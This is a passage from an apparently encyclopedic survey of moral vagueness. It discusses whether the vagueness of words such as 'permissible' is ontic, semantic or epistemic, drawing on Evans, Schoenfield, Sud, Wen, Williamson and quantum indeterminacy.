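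The least drastic reply is to accept the proof and say that objects can be vague in ways that don't involve their identity. Everest can have a fuzzy boundary and still be determinately distinct from every precise mass of rock. Harold Noonan, whom Williams quotes, thinks this is all the proof could establish. But this reply cannot account for vagueness in the case of Bob and Bill, where the question was about identity. Heck proposes a subtler version, on which we deny that every identity statement must be determinate but never assert that a particular one is indeterminate. Intuitionist mathematicians similarly refuse to say that every mathematical statement is true or false, but never say that a given statement is neither. On Heck's version, nobody could state an example of vague identity, so it would be hard to argue from examples.

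### Whether the proof reaches moral properties

When we wonder whether Darryl may look away for 34 seconds, we are not wondering whether one thing is identical to another. Evans's proof therefore does not directly threaten vague moral properties. Williams argues that it threatens them indirectly:

1. If it is vague whether a look is permissible, it is vague whether there exists such a thing as *the look's being permissible*. Call this state of affairs S.
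2. Compare the set of everything that is not a set with the set of everything that is not a set and is not S. These sets differ only if S exists.
3. It is therefore vague whether they are the same set.

The first step comes from Barnes and requires that states of affairs be extra items in the world, which exist only when the relevant thing has the relevant property. A moral realist can say that looks and permissibility exist without adding states of affairs. The second step comes from Katherine Hawley, who used it to question whether the standard axioms of set theory apply to everything. By Williams's own standards, the argument should not worry the realist much, because Williams thinks Evans's proof fails for such cases. The phrase "the set of everything that is not a set" could be indeterminate in reference because it is indeterminate, in the world itself, what exists.

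A shorter argument derives vague identity from moral vagueness. On the Barnes–Williams model, it is determinate that permissibility always goes together with some precise property, such as being a look of at most 35 seconds in circumstances like Darryl's, but indeterminate which one. If properties that necessarily go together are identical, then it is indeterminate which precise property permissibility *is*, and Evans's proof applies. But most robust realists already deny that permissibility is identical to any property defined by a number of seconds. They can reply that it is distinct from all of these properties, which is again the reply that requires them to give up the least.

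### The charge that only representations are vague

Bertrand Russell made a shorter objection than Evans's in 1923. He held that only representations can be vague or precise, so people who call the world vague are mistaking a feature of their language for a feature of what it describes. He was right that vague language does not prove the world vague, but it does not prove the world precise either, just as a blurred photograph does not show whether its subject was blurred or sharp. *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology* makes a similar criticism of Russell, arguing that a critic needs positive reasons for thinking that language is the source of vagueness and, better still, an argument that the world could not be vague. On this account, Evans made an advance by offering such an argument.

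One can also reserve the word "vague" for representations, but that would leave open whether anything is unsettled once the reference of every word is fixed.

Schoenfield lists Mark Sainsbury's 1994 paper, *Why the World Cannot Be Vague*, with Evans's among the challenges she does not try to answer. A charge associated with Sainsbury is that the ontic thesis has no clear content. The best reply is to state the thesis in a way that its opponents can understand and reject. Sud (2018), in *Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness*, takes such a statement from Timothy Williamson: there is vagueness in the world if and only if, for some thing and some property, it is indeterminate whether the thing has the property.

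This is not trivially true, even though it is indeterminate whether Harry has the property of baldness. A semantic theorist can accept that claim about Harry and reject the thesis. On her view, Harry definitely has or lacks each precise property, such as having fewer than 50,000 hairs, and it is only indeterminate which of them is baldness. The ontic theorist thinks there is a single property such that it is indeterminate whether Harry has it. The two sides therefore disagree about what properties there are. Someone who finds "indeterminate" obscure will find this statement obscure too, but the same complaint applies to the semantic theory, which also uses the word.

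Sud's own objection to worldly vagueness is that it complicates our theory of the world. Almost everyone agrees that some facts are precise and that some vagueness comes from words, and it is simpler to say that all facts are precise and all vagueness comes from words. Sud allows that other considerations can outweigh simplicity, and Williams believes they do. Williams thinks ordinary people take the world to contain vagueness, and that those who deny that it does have only two plausible options. They can accept an inexplicable fact about the exact nanosecond at which a decaying atom stops being uranium, or they can say that reality ultimately contains only microscopic particles and their properties, so that being uranium is nothing more than some arrangement of them.

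### Vague properties and the joints of nature

Williams's uranium example is a case of a pattern that Sud finds in debates about morality, consciousness, personal identity and much else. For morality, the pattern consists of three claims that supposedly cannot all be true:

- It is indeterminate whether some acts are permissible.
- Permissibility is perfectly natural.
- There is no vagueness in the world.

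Lewis calls the properties that mark the basic divisions in reality "perfectly natural". Things that share such a property really resemble each other, and these properties appear in the laws of nature. Negative charge is a standard example, and robust moral realists think permissibility is another. These realists can use the first two claims to argue for worldly vagueness. Their opponents can deny worldly vagueness and use the first claim to argue that permissibility is not perfectly natural.

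If the world is not vague, "permissible" is vague because it is indeterminate which of several precise properties it refers to. But if permissibility is perfectly natural, and determinately so, the word determinately refers to a perfectly natural property. At most one of the candidates can be perfectly natural, because a theory with dozens of basic moral properties differing by one second would be absurdly extravagant. "Permissible" would therefore seem to refer determinately to that one property, and so would not be vague after all.

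Sud points out that the last step is a mistake. Exactly one of the candidate masses of rock is a mountain, and "Kilimanjaro" determinately refers to a mountain, but the name is still vague because it is vague which mass is the mountain. In the same way, exactly one candidate for "permissible" could be perfectly natural while it is vague which one is. He proposes that the term "perfectly natural" is semantically vague, which would allow all three claims to be true.

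The best-known reason for resisting this is reference magnetism, the view that a word refers to whichever candidate best combines naturalness with fit to our use of the word. If exactly one candidate is perfectly natural, "permissible" should refer determinately to it. Sud replies that the theory need only say that a word refers to the best candidate, so if it is vague which candidate is best, it is vague what the word refers to. Lewis himself expected some vagueness of this sort, because nothing fixes how much naturalness makes up for a given loss of fit.

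Sud still has to explain why "perfectly natural" would be vague. He says Lewis introduced it as a theoretical term, and such terms get their meaning from their role in a theory. Sometimes two properties fill the role equally well. Newton's word "mass", for example, may have been indeterminate between two quantities that relativity distinguishes. Or the role may be described in vague words, and Sud thinks "resemblance" is such a word. Suppose Mary is a person and Bob₁ to Bob₁₀₀ form a sorites series from a clear person to a clear non-person. If being a person is perfectly natural, then Mary really resembles Bob₁ in this respect and does not resemble Bob₁₀₀, but no particular Bob seems to be the last one she resembles.

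This example does not show that the vagueness is semantic. An ontic theorist would expect the same series, because she thinks reality does not settle which of the Bobs are people or, therefore, which of them resemble Mary. Sud offers his proposal to those who already want to keep all three claims, and for them it is enough that the claims are consistent. Because the claims are consistent, nobody can infer a vague world from vague morality and robust realism without first ruling out vagueness in "perfectly natural".

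The proposal may not, however, satisfy a moral realist who wanted reality to single out the line between right and wrong. On the model of three cutoffs, one of the three precise properties is permissibility and belongs to the basic structure of reality, but it is indeterminate which one, because we have left a philosophers' term imprecise. Barnes would count indeterminacy about what is fundamental as vagueness in the world. Sud answers that our words can make it indeterminate what is fundamental without indeterminacy itself being a fundamental feature of reality.

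### Quantum systems without definite values

The examples of Everest, Bob and uranium are weak evidence for vagueness in the world, because a semantic theorist can always point to a word whose use doesn't fully settle what it applies to. Many philosophers have looked for a better example in quantum mechanics, since its quantities have exact mathematical definitions.

An electron has a quantity called spin, and measuring it along a vertical axis always gives "up" or "down". In the state |↑⟩ the result is certain to be up, and in |↓⟩ it is certain to be down. An electron can also be in the state (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2, in which each result has a probability of one half. The eigenstate–eigenvalue link is a traditional rule that, roughly, a system has a definite value of a quantity only if measuring the quantity is certain to give that value. By this rule, an electron in the combined state has neither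 vertical spin up nor vertical spin down, although it has a definite spin along a horizontal axis.

In *Classical logic and quantum properties*, Fraser, Miller and Wilson apply Wilson's account of indeterminacy to this electron. On that account, the electron has the general property of having a vertical spin, but neither of that property's specific versions. They show that, given the traditional rule, every quantum system lacks a definite value for almost all of its quantities.

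Alternatively, the electron could have a definite vertical spin that we don't know. In 1967, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved a theorem that makes this kind of explanation hard to defend in general. Their example was a different type of particle, called spin-1. If we measure the square of its spin along any three perpendicular directions, quantum mechanics predicts that we will get 1 twice and 0 once, in suitable units. Kochen and Specker found a finite set of directions for which no assignment of 1s and 0s obeys this rule in every perpendicular triple. The particle therefore cannot have had all these values before we measured them, at least if the value for a direction does not depend on which other directions we measure with it.

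The theorem is a problem for Barnes and Williams because each of their candidate worlds is complete, so it would have to give a value for every direction. No complete assignment obeys the rule, so every such world misrepresents the particle and no candidates are left. Philosophers call this *deep* indeterminacy, because there is no way to make reality completely precise. In *Modelling deep indeterminacy*, Darby and Pickup repair the model by replacing complete worlds with situations, which are local and incomplete, so each can assign some of the values without assigning them all.

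Darryl's case has no such problem, since the cutoffs of 30, 35 and 40 seconds each give a consistent verdict on every look. The Barnes–Williams model may therefore suit morality even if it fails for physics. But then its defenders cannot use the quantum case as evidence for the kind of indeterminacy they find in morality. Wilson's model fits the electron well, but applied to Darryl it puts two sharp lines around a middle region.

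Critics deny that quantum theory shows any indeterminacy. The traditional rule about definite values is optional, and interpretations of quantum mechanics disagree about it. Bohmian mechanics, for instance, gives every particle a definite position at all times and escapes the Kochen–Specker theorem because it does not treat every measurement as revealing a value that was already there. David Glick, whose view Fraser and colleagues report, keeps the rule about specific values but denies that the electron has the general property of vertical spin when it has neither specific value. A thing that lacks a property altogether is not indeterminate in that respect, just as the number seven is not indeterminate in colour. Menon, in *On algebraic object naturalism and metaphysical indeterminacy in quantum mechanics*, uses the mathematical structures of physical theories to identify which properties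 are fundamental, and argues that the resulting standard of determinacy rules out deep indeterminacy.

Glick's objection is hard to answer because the physics is compatible with describing the electron either as having an unspecific vertical spin or as having none. Measuring the electron cannot settle which description is correct, since the expected results are the same on both.

Those who accept quantum indeterminacy also disagree about its logic. Some think it requires quantum logic, which gives up parts of classical logic. Fraser and colleagues reply that this view confuses the value of a quantity with the truth value of a sentence. An electron can lack a value for vertical spin while "its vertical spin is up" and "its vertical spin is down" are both false. Calosi and Toader (2025), in *Bivalent Quantum Indeterminacy*, argue that a quantum logic can account for the indeterminacy and still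 make every sentence true or false. Arroyo and Valvassori (2025), in *Incomplete Yet Existent Objects*, turn to a version of Meinongianism, a theory on which some objects are incomplete. As of 2025, philosophers had not agreed on how to describe quantum indeterminacy, or on whether it exists.

Even if the electron's spin is indeterminate, it may not be vague. The states cos θ|↑⟩ + sin θ|↓⟩ form a series that starts at |↑⟩ when θ is 0 and moves gradually towards |↓⟩. On the traditional rule, the electron has a definite vertical spin when θ is exactly 0 and loses it as soon as θ is any larger. The indeterminate region therefore has a sharp edge, whereas no single second seems to mark the edge of Darryl's. Some philosophers prefer a more permissive rule, on which a state close enough to |↑⟩ counts as up. "Close enough" could well be vague, but a semantic theorist would say this is only because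 nobody has chosen a threshold.

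## Whether the vagueness of moral words lies in language

A semantic theorist can say that nobody has chosen a threshold for where "close enough" ends, and can say the same about "permissible". Schoenfield argues that some moral realists cannot accept this answer about "permissible". She holds that if a robust form of moral realism is true and there is moral vagueness, then that vagueness is ontic.

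Robust realists hold that moral properties do not depend on what we think or say. Philosophers who base morality on attitudes or agreements reject this, so the thesis implies nothing about their views. It also implies nothing about theories without moral vagueness. One example is a utilitarian theory on which we must always produce the most pleasure and it is always precise which act does so. Another only ranks acts as better or worse and never calls them permissible or wrong.

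Schoenfield argues for ontic vagueness by elimination and offers no positive defence of it. Readers who find ontic vagueness incredible can instead take her argument as a reason to give up either robust realism or moral vagueness. Like Barnes, she allows that vagueness can be both ontic and semantic. She therefore objects only to purely semantic accounts, on which moral vagueness would disappear if our language were perfect.

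### Borrowing vagueness from descriptive words

Many people are drawn to a simple semantic explanation: a nineteen-week embryo is a borderline case of something we may destroy because it is a borderline case of a person, and "person" is vague in the same way as "red". Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, points out that this assumes more than it seems to. Most philosophers agree that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ descriptively, but that doesn't establish that indecisive conventions for the word "person" make the word "permissible" vague. The embryo resembles a zygote in some morally important ways and a newborn child in others, which could explain why we hesitate over both words even if neither word's vagueness comes from the other's.

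Dougherty describes two ways that the vagueness of descriptive words could carry over to moral ones. First, some form of speech might have moral authority, such as a religious law, a hypothetical social contract or the advice of an ideal adviser. If the law contains the sentence "Don't destroy any fetus that is a person!", then the vagueness of "person" carries over to "permissible". Second, a moral word might mean the same as a descriptive one, for example if "right" meant "productive of the most pleasure possible". A robust realist cannot accept that a text or an agreement determines what is permissible. She could accept that the words are synonyms, but few philosophers do, because it always seems to be an open question whether the act that produces the most pleasure is right.

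### What a survey of word use could settle

A more direct explanation is that our conventions for "permissible" leave some cases open. Schoenfield tests this by considering slightly different conventions, such as those of Liberal, the community whose members call a 50-second look permissible. A word is *shifty* if small differences in how people apply it change what it refers to, and *stable* if they do not. "Bald" is shifty, because if a community freely called men with more hair bald, its word "bald" would cover more men than ours does.

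Suppose "permissible" is shifty too. Then a father in Liberal speaks truly when he says "A 50-second look is permissible", although Darryl would speak falsely if he said the same thing in the same circumstances. A realist has to explain this by saying that the two men use the word for slightly different properties, because she cannot say that the practice in Liberal makes the look permissible there. Schoenfield grants that this is technically consistent with realism, since the look is impermissible in both places.

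The difficulty appears when people deliberate. If Cheryl carries her pregnancy to term, she and her partner will miss a long-planned holiday with friends. Missing it would not greatly affect their lives, but on the whole they would prefer that the fetus not be born. Suppose that an abortion for this reason is permissible after one day and impermissible after nine months. They agonise over whether it is permissible at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist then gives them data on how people in their community use "permissible". Cheryl and her partner, both experts in the philosophy of language, study the data all night. They find that the abortion counts as permissible on every way of making the word precise that fits the data, and they conclude, with relief, that it is permissible.

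If "permissible" is shifty, this is good reasoning. Schoenfield thinks it is absurd, especially for a realist, though it would be a sensible way to settle a question about baldness. Her objection is that shifty accounts allow Cheryl to *find out* what is permissible from linguistic data, not that they make permissibility depend on how people talk. She does not deny that other people's moral opinions might be evidence, as testimony sometimes is. But in this story the data would settle the question even if the speakers had no moral insight, because the data show what their word refers to.

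One objection is that everybody has this problem, because an abortion is permissible if and only if the English sentence "It is permissible" is true of it. Anyone who learns what "permissible" refers to can therefore answer the moral question. Schoenfield replies that if the word is stable, Cheryl cannot learn what it refers to from a survey alone. She would also need to know some moral facts, and it is not surprising that moral facts help to answer moral questions.

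Dougherty reaches a similar conclusion by considering cases that usage leaves open. Suppose you cannot decide whether a reddish-orange patch is red. If you learn that the conventions for "red" do not cover it, you should stop worrying. But if you are worried about whether you may destroy a nineteen-week fetus, learning that the conventions for "permissible" do not cover the case does not seem to resolve your worry. This is weaker evidence than the survey case, since you may still be worried only because you have to act, whereas nobody has to do anything about the patch.

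Shifty accounts also imply that some apparent disagreements are misunderstandings. If we and the Liberals use "permissible" for different properties, we can call a 50-second look impermissible, they can call it permissible, and both sides can be right.

### Attempts to rescue shifty accounts

Abasnezhad (2019), in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness*, replies that the survey objection wrongly presupposes that linguistic data can settle moral indeterminacies. But Cheryl's data show that there was no indeterminacy to settle, since every admissible precisification allows the abortion. Schoenfield needs only the weaker assumption that people are sometimes unsure about a case that usage in fact covers, which is hard for a shifty theorist to deny.

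John Hawthorne raises a different doubt, reported in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness* (Wen 2024). A survey may tell us which property a word picks out without telling us whether a particular act has that property. This is true of many words. Learning that "gold" refers to a certain metal does not tell you whether your ring is made of it. But on a simple shifty account, "permissible" refers to the property that best fits what people call permissible. If every candidate property that fits the data includes the 150-day abortion, Cheryl can infer that the abortion is permissible without knowing anything else about the property.

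Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, asks whether we need moral knowledge to settle deliberation. His question bears on the survey case, though he is not discussing it. If learning that an act is permissible never settles what to do, then a survey's failure to settle it is not a problem specific to shifty accounts. The objection still holds if we state it in terms of knowledge, because it is odd that Cheryl could learn from facts about speech whether the abortion is permissible.

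Wen defends a complete shifty account, on which a borderline moral sentence is true on some precisifications and false on others, and so has no truth value. Wen explains how moral words get their reference by extending Gareth Evans's 1973 theory of names. On this theory, speakers gradually build a file of descriptions for a name, and the name refers to whatever the dominant descriptions fit. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. After Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors, people began adding descriptions of the island to the file, and those descriptions eventually dominated. Similarly, speakers can add "applies to aborting at 150 days" to the file for "permissible", and a large enough change in the file shifts the word's reference.

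Wen answers the survey objection by arguing that our use of a word contributes to its meaning without fully controlling it, just as human activity contributes to global warming though nobody controls how far temperatures will rise. Speakers cannot predict when a word's meaning will change or what it will become. They cannot even ensure that the word will refer to anything. If villagers use "Goldilocks" for twin sisters without realizing there are two of them, the information they associate with the name may fit neither girl.

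The objection is about knowledge, so this reply about control does not answer it. Scientists can measure the temperature of the atmosphere even though nobody controls it. If the other factors that fix reference are facts about the history of a word, or about how large a change has to be, the anthropologist can put them in the folders too. Cheryl's survey would be inadequate only if something besides facts about language helped to fix the reference. If moral facts did so, they would presumably limit how far usage could change what the word refers to, and the account would no longer be very shifty.

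Wen's examples of precisifications, or ways of making a word precise, also fit disagreement better than vagueness. In one, a pro-abortion philosopher applies "permissible" to an abortion at 150 days, and in another, an anti-abortion activist does not. If every such verdict is an admissible precisification, most controversial moral claims have no truth value, but a realist will say that in many of these controversies one side is wrong.

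Wen recognises that realists may object that "water" picks out H2O however people apply the word, and that "permissible" should be tied to its property just as securely. Wen replies that usage may shift the meanings of vague words only slightly. If our moral language changed radically, we would probably be very different creatures, and a robust realist theory might still be true of each kind of creature. Wen's fallback is *minimal* realism, on which some moral claims are true, but "It is a fact that genocide is wrong" adds nothing to "Genocide is wrong". Wen cites a 2020 poll in which about 62% of the philosophers surveyed were moral realists, but that figure does not show how many would settle for the minimal kind.

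The paper concedes that the shifty account will probably give robust realists "a hard time". Adopting minimal realism instead does not challenge Schoenfield's thesis, which is only about robust realism. It may not answer the survey objection either, since a minimal realist who agonises over an abortion would find the folders just as unhelpful.

### What could hold the reference still

If "permissible" is stable, a semantic theorist has to explain why it differs from most vague words, which are shifty. On some theories, a speaker's purposes help to fix what a vague word covers. If I call my neighbour the tall man in the crowd to help you find him, that purpose helps to determine who counts as tall. On such theories, a word could be stable if different communities used it for the same purposes. Schoenfield replies that these theories do not suit moral words, because when Cheryl asks whether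 the abortion is permissible, she often just wants to know whether it is, and has no further purpose that could fix the meaning.

A robust realist can instead appeal to reference magnetism. If permissibility is a natural property, it could attract the word "permissible" even when communities use the word slightly differently. But if the word refers to a single precise property for this reason, its reference is stable and it is no longer semantically vague.

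Dougherty describes how a word could be vague even though the world contributes to its meaning. In the example, Jasmine is a great ape who is an ancestor of all living orangutans and differs slightly from them in her genes. A group of apes that includes Jasmine and one that excludes her may be equally natural, and the conventions for "orangutan" may not favour either. The word would then be vague. Moral properties could be similar. Richard Boyd, for example, identifies moral goodness with a cluster of things that serve human needs. He holds that such a cluster is unavoidably indeterminate, because a more precise definition would be scientifically misleading.

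In Darryl's case, suppose there are eleven equally natural properties, with limits from 30 to 40 seconds. Schoenfield asks whether a community's use of the word can narrow them down. If it can, one community might settle that looks of more than 35 seconds are impermissible and leave only shorter looks open, while another might settle that looks of up to 35 seconds are permissible and leave only longer looks open. The word is then shifty within this range, and Darryl could learn something about his duties from a survey showing which community he lives in.

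It would also be strange if use could not narrow the range, because the word would then not determinately exclude a 40-second look even if everyone agreed without hesitation that it was impermissible. Schoenfield infers that the vagueness is ontic, because no change in how people apply the word could remove it. She adds that reference magnetism does not predict this. Magnetism is supposed to pull words from less natural properties to more natural ones, not to stop a community from choosing between equally natural ones.

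Her other candidate is *conceptual role semantics*, on which a word's reference depends on its role in reasoning. Ralph Wedgwood developed a version for "better". When I judge that it is better for me to do one thing than another, I move from this judgement to a preference for doing it. On his theory, "better" refers to whichever relation makes this move valid, so that it always leads to a correct preference. That relation stays the same if a community applies "better" slightly differently, so the word is stable. To settle her question, Cheryl would need to ask a philosopher who knows what practical reasoning requires, rather than an anthropologist.

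It is vague how many lives must be at stake before it is better to amputate an innocent person's arm than to let people die. One life is too few, and a billion is enough. Part of the explanation might be that the role of "better" is itself indeterminate. Perhaps it is unsettled whether the word takes into account what the agent doesn't know. But choosing one of these readings does not provide an exact number of lives. Schoenfield concludes that the indeterminacy must concern which relation makes the rules of practical reasoning valid. She argues that this leads back to ontic vagueness:

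1. A perfect language, which describes fundamental reality completely, must contain moral words if robust realism is true.
2. On conceptual role semantics, moral properties and relations are the ones that make certain rules of practical reasoning valid. The perfect language therefore has words for these.
3. It is indeterminate which properties and relations make the rules valid.
4. If the words in the perfect language referred to precise ones, those precise ones would be what makes the rules valid, and line 3 would be false.
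5. The moral words in the perfect language are therefore vague. By Barnes's test, the vagueness is ontic.

A defender might object to line 4 by saying that each moral word in the perfect language refers to one precise property, though it is indeterminate whether that property makes the rules valid. Schoenfield replies that something would then have to determine which precise property the word refers to. The most likely candidate is how people use the word, which would make the word shifty again.

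### Stable words with several candidate meanings

Sud thinks that conceptual role semantics lets a robust realist avoid both shifty words and ontic vagueness. He first explains why naive reference magnetism does not. The following table assigns made-up scores for naturalness and for fit with use to three limits on how long Darryl may look away, first for us and then for a slightly laxer community. Under naive reference magnetism, the limit with the highest total determines what each community's moral word refers to.

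| Longest permissible look | Naturalness | Fit with our use | Our total | Fit with laxer use | Their total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 35 seconds | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 40 seconds | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 10 |

For us, the three candidates fit equally well, so "permissible" is vague. In the laxer community, the 40-second candidate fits best, so the word determinately refers to something that our word does not determinately refer to. Giving naturalness more weight would not change this, because the candidates are equally natural and even the smallest difference in fit would decide between them.

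Sud's solution gives no weight to our habits of applying a word. His example is "wrong", and he draws on work by Wedgwood and J. R. G. Williams. When we accept that an act is wrong, we infer that we should blame people who do it. "Wrong" refers to whatever property makes this inference most rational. It does not refer to being disapproved of by Donald Trump, because blaming people on that basis would be less rational. A community that calls slightly different acts wrong but draws the same inference uses the word for the same property, so the word is stable.

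The word "wrong" can also be semantically vague. Suppose it is indeterminate whether it is wrong to amputate an innocent bystander's arm to save five people. On Sud's view, there are several precise properties close to wrongness. The amputation has one of them, wrong₁, but lacks another, wrong₂. He finds it incredible that blaming people for doing what is wrong₁ is determinately more rational than blaming them for doing what is wrong₂, or the reverse. If the two are equally rational, both properties are candidates for what "wrong" refers to, and nothing about how we use the word can settle which one it is.

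One candidate may instead be the most rational, but with no settled answer about which, because words such as "blame" and "rational" are themselves vague. Sud makes a similar proposal about "perfectly natural".

Schoenfield does not discuss ties in conceptual role semantics, possibly because Wedgwood's formula rules them out. Under that formula, "better" refers to the relation that holds if and only if the corresponding preference is correct. Two relations that hold in different cases cannot both meet this condition. A robust realist who wants to allow ties therefore needs Sud's looser formula, under which a word refers to the property that makes an inference most rational.

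The survey objection does not apply to this account. Data about which acts people call wrong would not help Cheryl, because those habits do not affect what "wrong" refers to. Data about which inferences people draw would help only if she also knew which property makes blame rational, which is a moral question.

A critic could object that "rational" is also an evaluative word, so its vagueness needs the same explanation. Sud answers that he only has to describe a consistent position on which all this vagueness is semantic, and that assuming vagueness about rationality must be ontic would beg the question. This is enough to answer an argument by elimination. But someone who is also a robust realist about rationality may then need many precise properties of rationality as well as of wrongness.

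### Whether a perfect language would still be vague

Schoenfield's five-step argument seems to apply to this account too, since it is indeterminate which property makes blame most rational. Sud rejects the argument for two reasons. One is that Schoenfield uses Barnes's test without Sud's repair, which restricts the test to languages whose words all have a settled reference and allows languages that nobody could speak. Conceptual role semantics explains how people's words get their meanings, but an artificial language could assign one word to wrong₁ and another to wrong₂. That language would describe moral reality completely, and none of its claims would be indeterminate.

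Sud also argues that her conclusion does not follow even if people must be able to speak the perfect language. Its moral words need not have the same role as the English word "wrong". Perhaps its speakers would blame people slightly more severely for doing what is wrong₂ than for doing what is wrong₁. Each word would then have its own precise role. He admits that it is hard to believe anyone could speak this language, because no real speaker could appreciate such tiny differences. He takes this as a reason not to define ontic vagueness in terms of which languages people can speak.

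Whether the precise language exists at all, however, depends on which moral properties there are.

### A multitude of moral properties

The drawback of Sud's account is that moral reality must contain a precise property for every admissible way of drawing the line. Darryl's case requires eleven such properties if the limits run from 30 to 40 seconds in whole seconds. If the limits in Cheryl's case can vary independently and also have eleven possible values, the two cases together require 121. The number grows quickly with smaller units of time and more cases.

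A robust realist can say that all these properties are fundamental, which adds a very large number of properties to the basic structure of reality. Or she can say that they depend on a few undiscovered fundamental moral properties, much as many precise kinds of baldness depend on a few physical properties. This requires fewer fundamental properties, but permissibility itself would not be one of them, and the realist would have to explain what is fundamental instead. Sud concedes that neither option may be attractive. He replies that stability does not create this problem, because any robust realist who treats moral vagueness as semantic has to accept one of the two options even if moral words are not stable.

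Theories like this also have a moral drawback. Dougherty observes that, if they are right, no exact set of acts stands out as the permissible ones with what he calls a "special ethical glow". A 34-second look would have one of the precise properties and lack another, and there would be nothing more to discover about whether it is permissible. A realist who wanted reality to single out the line between right and wrong may find many almost identical lines as disappointing as a single blurred one.

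### What is left of the elimination

Schoenfield's case against shifty accounts largely holds for robust realists, because Wen does not explain why Cheryl could not learn the answer from a sufficiently detailed survey. Schoenfield's case against stable accounts is weaker, because Sud describes one that is consistent and purely semantic. To rule it out, Schoenfield would have to show that there are not many precise moral properties, and the stability of moral words does not show this. Sud says that someone should accept ontic vagueness if she rejects undiscovered fundamental properties, insists that people could speak the perfect language, and doubts that they could draw such fine distinctions. But that argument relies on those three commitments, not on the stability of "wrong".

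Sud points out that "conscious" and "person", like moral words, seem both stable and vague, so an argument from stability to ontic vagueness would also apply to consciousness and personal identity.

The problem remains for those who reject moral realism. Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe moral facts. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, argues that they have trouble explaining how borderline moral claims differ in status from clear ones. He proposes to explain the difference by how borderline questions resist inquiry.

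A robust realist who finds the multitude of properties too extravagant can still avoid ontic vagueness by holding that there is one precise line whose location we do not know. Much like Schoenfield, Pruss (2022) starts from robust realism and the thought that questions about obligation are not merely verbal. He concludes that moral obligation is ultimately sharp, but that the usual epistemicist explanation of our ignorance, which appeals to small shifts in how words are used, cannot be right.

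## Whether moral boundaries are sharp but unknowable

Epistemicists think Darryl's time runs out at an exact moment that he cannot discover. A realist who agrees can keep classical logic and a single precise line between right and wrong, but she has to explain why nobody can find it. The explanation matters most if the line comes from how people use the word "permissible", because it would be odd for speakers to set a limit that none of them could identify.

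### Why a lucky guess would not be knowledge

Williamson's explanation assumes that knowledge must be *safe*, which means roughly that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. In an example that Schoenfield quotes, someone correctly judges that baldness is the property of having fewer than 3,832 hairs on the scalp. People could easily have used "bald" slightly differently, so that it referred to having fewer than 3,831 hairs. Whatever led her to make the judgement would still have led her to make it in the same words, but the judgement would have been false. Her actual judgement is therefore true but too lucky to be knowledge.

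Suppose that 34 seconds is the longest permissible look, and that Darryl guesses "34 is the limit". If a few more parents had called 35-second looks permissible, the word "permissible" might have applied to those looks too. The same guess would then have been wrong because Darryl's sentence would have meant something slightly different, even though his duties would have been the same. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, calls this sensitivity of meaning to small changes in use *semantic plasticity*.

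Following Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor, Schoenfield identifies two roles for plasticity in Williamson's theory. It explains why we cannot say where the cutoffs are, and it distinguishes vagueness from other kinds of ignorance. For example, nobody knows how many stars there are, but this is not because a small change in our use of "star" would have changed the answer.

The theory implies less ignorance than it may seem to. Williamson claims only that humans cannot find the cutoffs by their own powers, and he allows that far more powerful beings might. Hawthorne adds that a fact can be unknowable under one description and obvious under another. He uses "Roger" to name the number 1 if he is happy and 0 if he is not. If he is a borderline case of "happy", nobody can know that Roger is 1. But if he is in fact happy, "Roger is 1" arguably expresses the obvious fact that 1 is 1.

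### Whether usage could give Cheryl the answer

Schoenfield argues that a realist cannot use Williamson's explanation, because it works only if "permissible" is "shifty", meaning that small changes in how people use the word would change what it refers to. If it were, Cheryl, the woman in Schoenfield's example, could in principle settle whether her abortion is permissible by learning enough about how her community speaks.

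Hawthorne replies that this misunderstands the theory. Williamson accepts that use, together with the speakers' surroundings, fixes what a word means, but he denies that there is any method for working out the meaning from the use. If the case is borderline, Cheryl could not know whether the abortion is permissible even if her folders contained every relevant fact about speech and about her pregnancy. She would also need to know a conditional of the form "if the facts are like this, the abortion is permissible". That conditional may be a necessary truth, but she cannot know it, because the word "permissible" could easily have meant something that made it false.

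Hawthorne grants that a being who knew in complete detail how meaning depends on the physical world could tell Cheryl whether "permissible" applies to her abortion. He finds nothing absurd in her treating the question as settled, since her source would know vastly more than any anthropologist.

This reply works for borderline cases, but in Schoenfield's story, usage does cover Cheryl's abortion. Similarly, an anxious father might be unsure whether a 20-second look is permissible, though nearly everyone says without hesitation that it is. No small change in how people use "permissible" would have excluded this look, so plasticity does not stop him from learning the answer. If "permissible" is shifty, a survey would be excellent evidence that it covers 20-second looks, even if he had no respect for his neighbours' moral judgement. A robust realist should still find that strange. Hawthorne has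 shown that surveys cannot resolve moral vagueness, but not that they are irrelevant to moral questions.

### Truths without truthmakers and arbitrary reference

Schoenfield considers two other explanations of why the cutoffs are unknowable. Roy Sorensen holds that some claims about borderline cases are true but have no *truthmaker*, meaning that nothing in the world makes them true. On his view, we know contingent truths through causal connections with their truthmakers, so we cannot know a contingent truth that has none.

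Schoenfield gives three reasons why this does not suit moral realism:

- Mark Jago has argued that, on Sorensen's view, only contingent truths can lack truthmakers because of vagueness. Realists usually think that moral truths are necessary.
- Realists do not think that we know moral truths through causal contact with their truthmakers, any more than we know mathematical truths that way. A missing truthmaker would therefore not explain moral ignorance.
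- Sorensen's cutoffs are unknowable in principle, even for beings much cleverer than us, and some philosophers deny that moral facts could be like that.

The second explanation extends a proposal by Wylie Breckenridge and Magidor. They suggest that when we say "Let *n* be a natural number", "*n*" refers to a particular number, though nothing explains why it refers to that one. Kearns and Magidor have some sympathy with applying this to vague words. "Permissible" would then refer to one of many precise properties, as if chosen by lottery, and we would not know which one.

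But "*n*" is not vague, so arbitrary reference does not explain what is special about vagueness, as Kearns and Magidor acknowledge. Schoenfield adds a dilemma. If nobody could know which property won the lottery, some moral facts are unknowable in principle. If somebody could, then Cheryl could settle her question by learning the result, which is no better than taking a survey. Schoenfield also asks why the result should motivate anyone. If Cheryl wants an abortion, it is hard to see why she should refrain because a word happens to refer to one property and not its neighbour.

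### Sharp lines that are not vague

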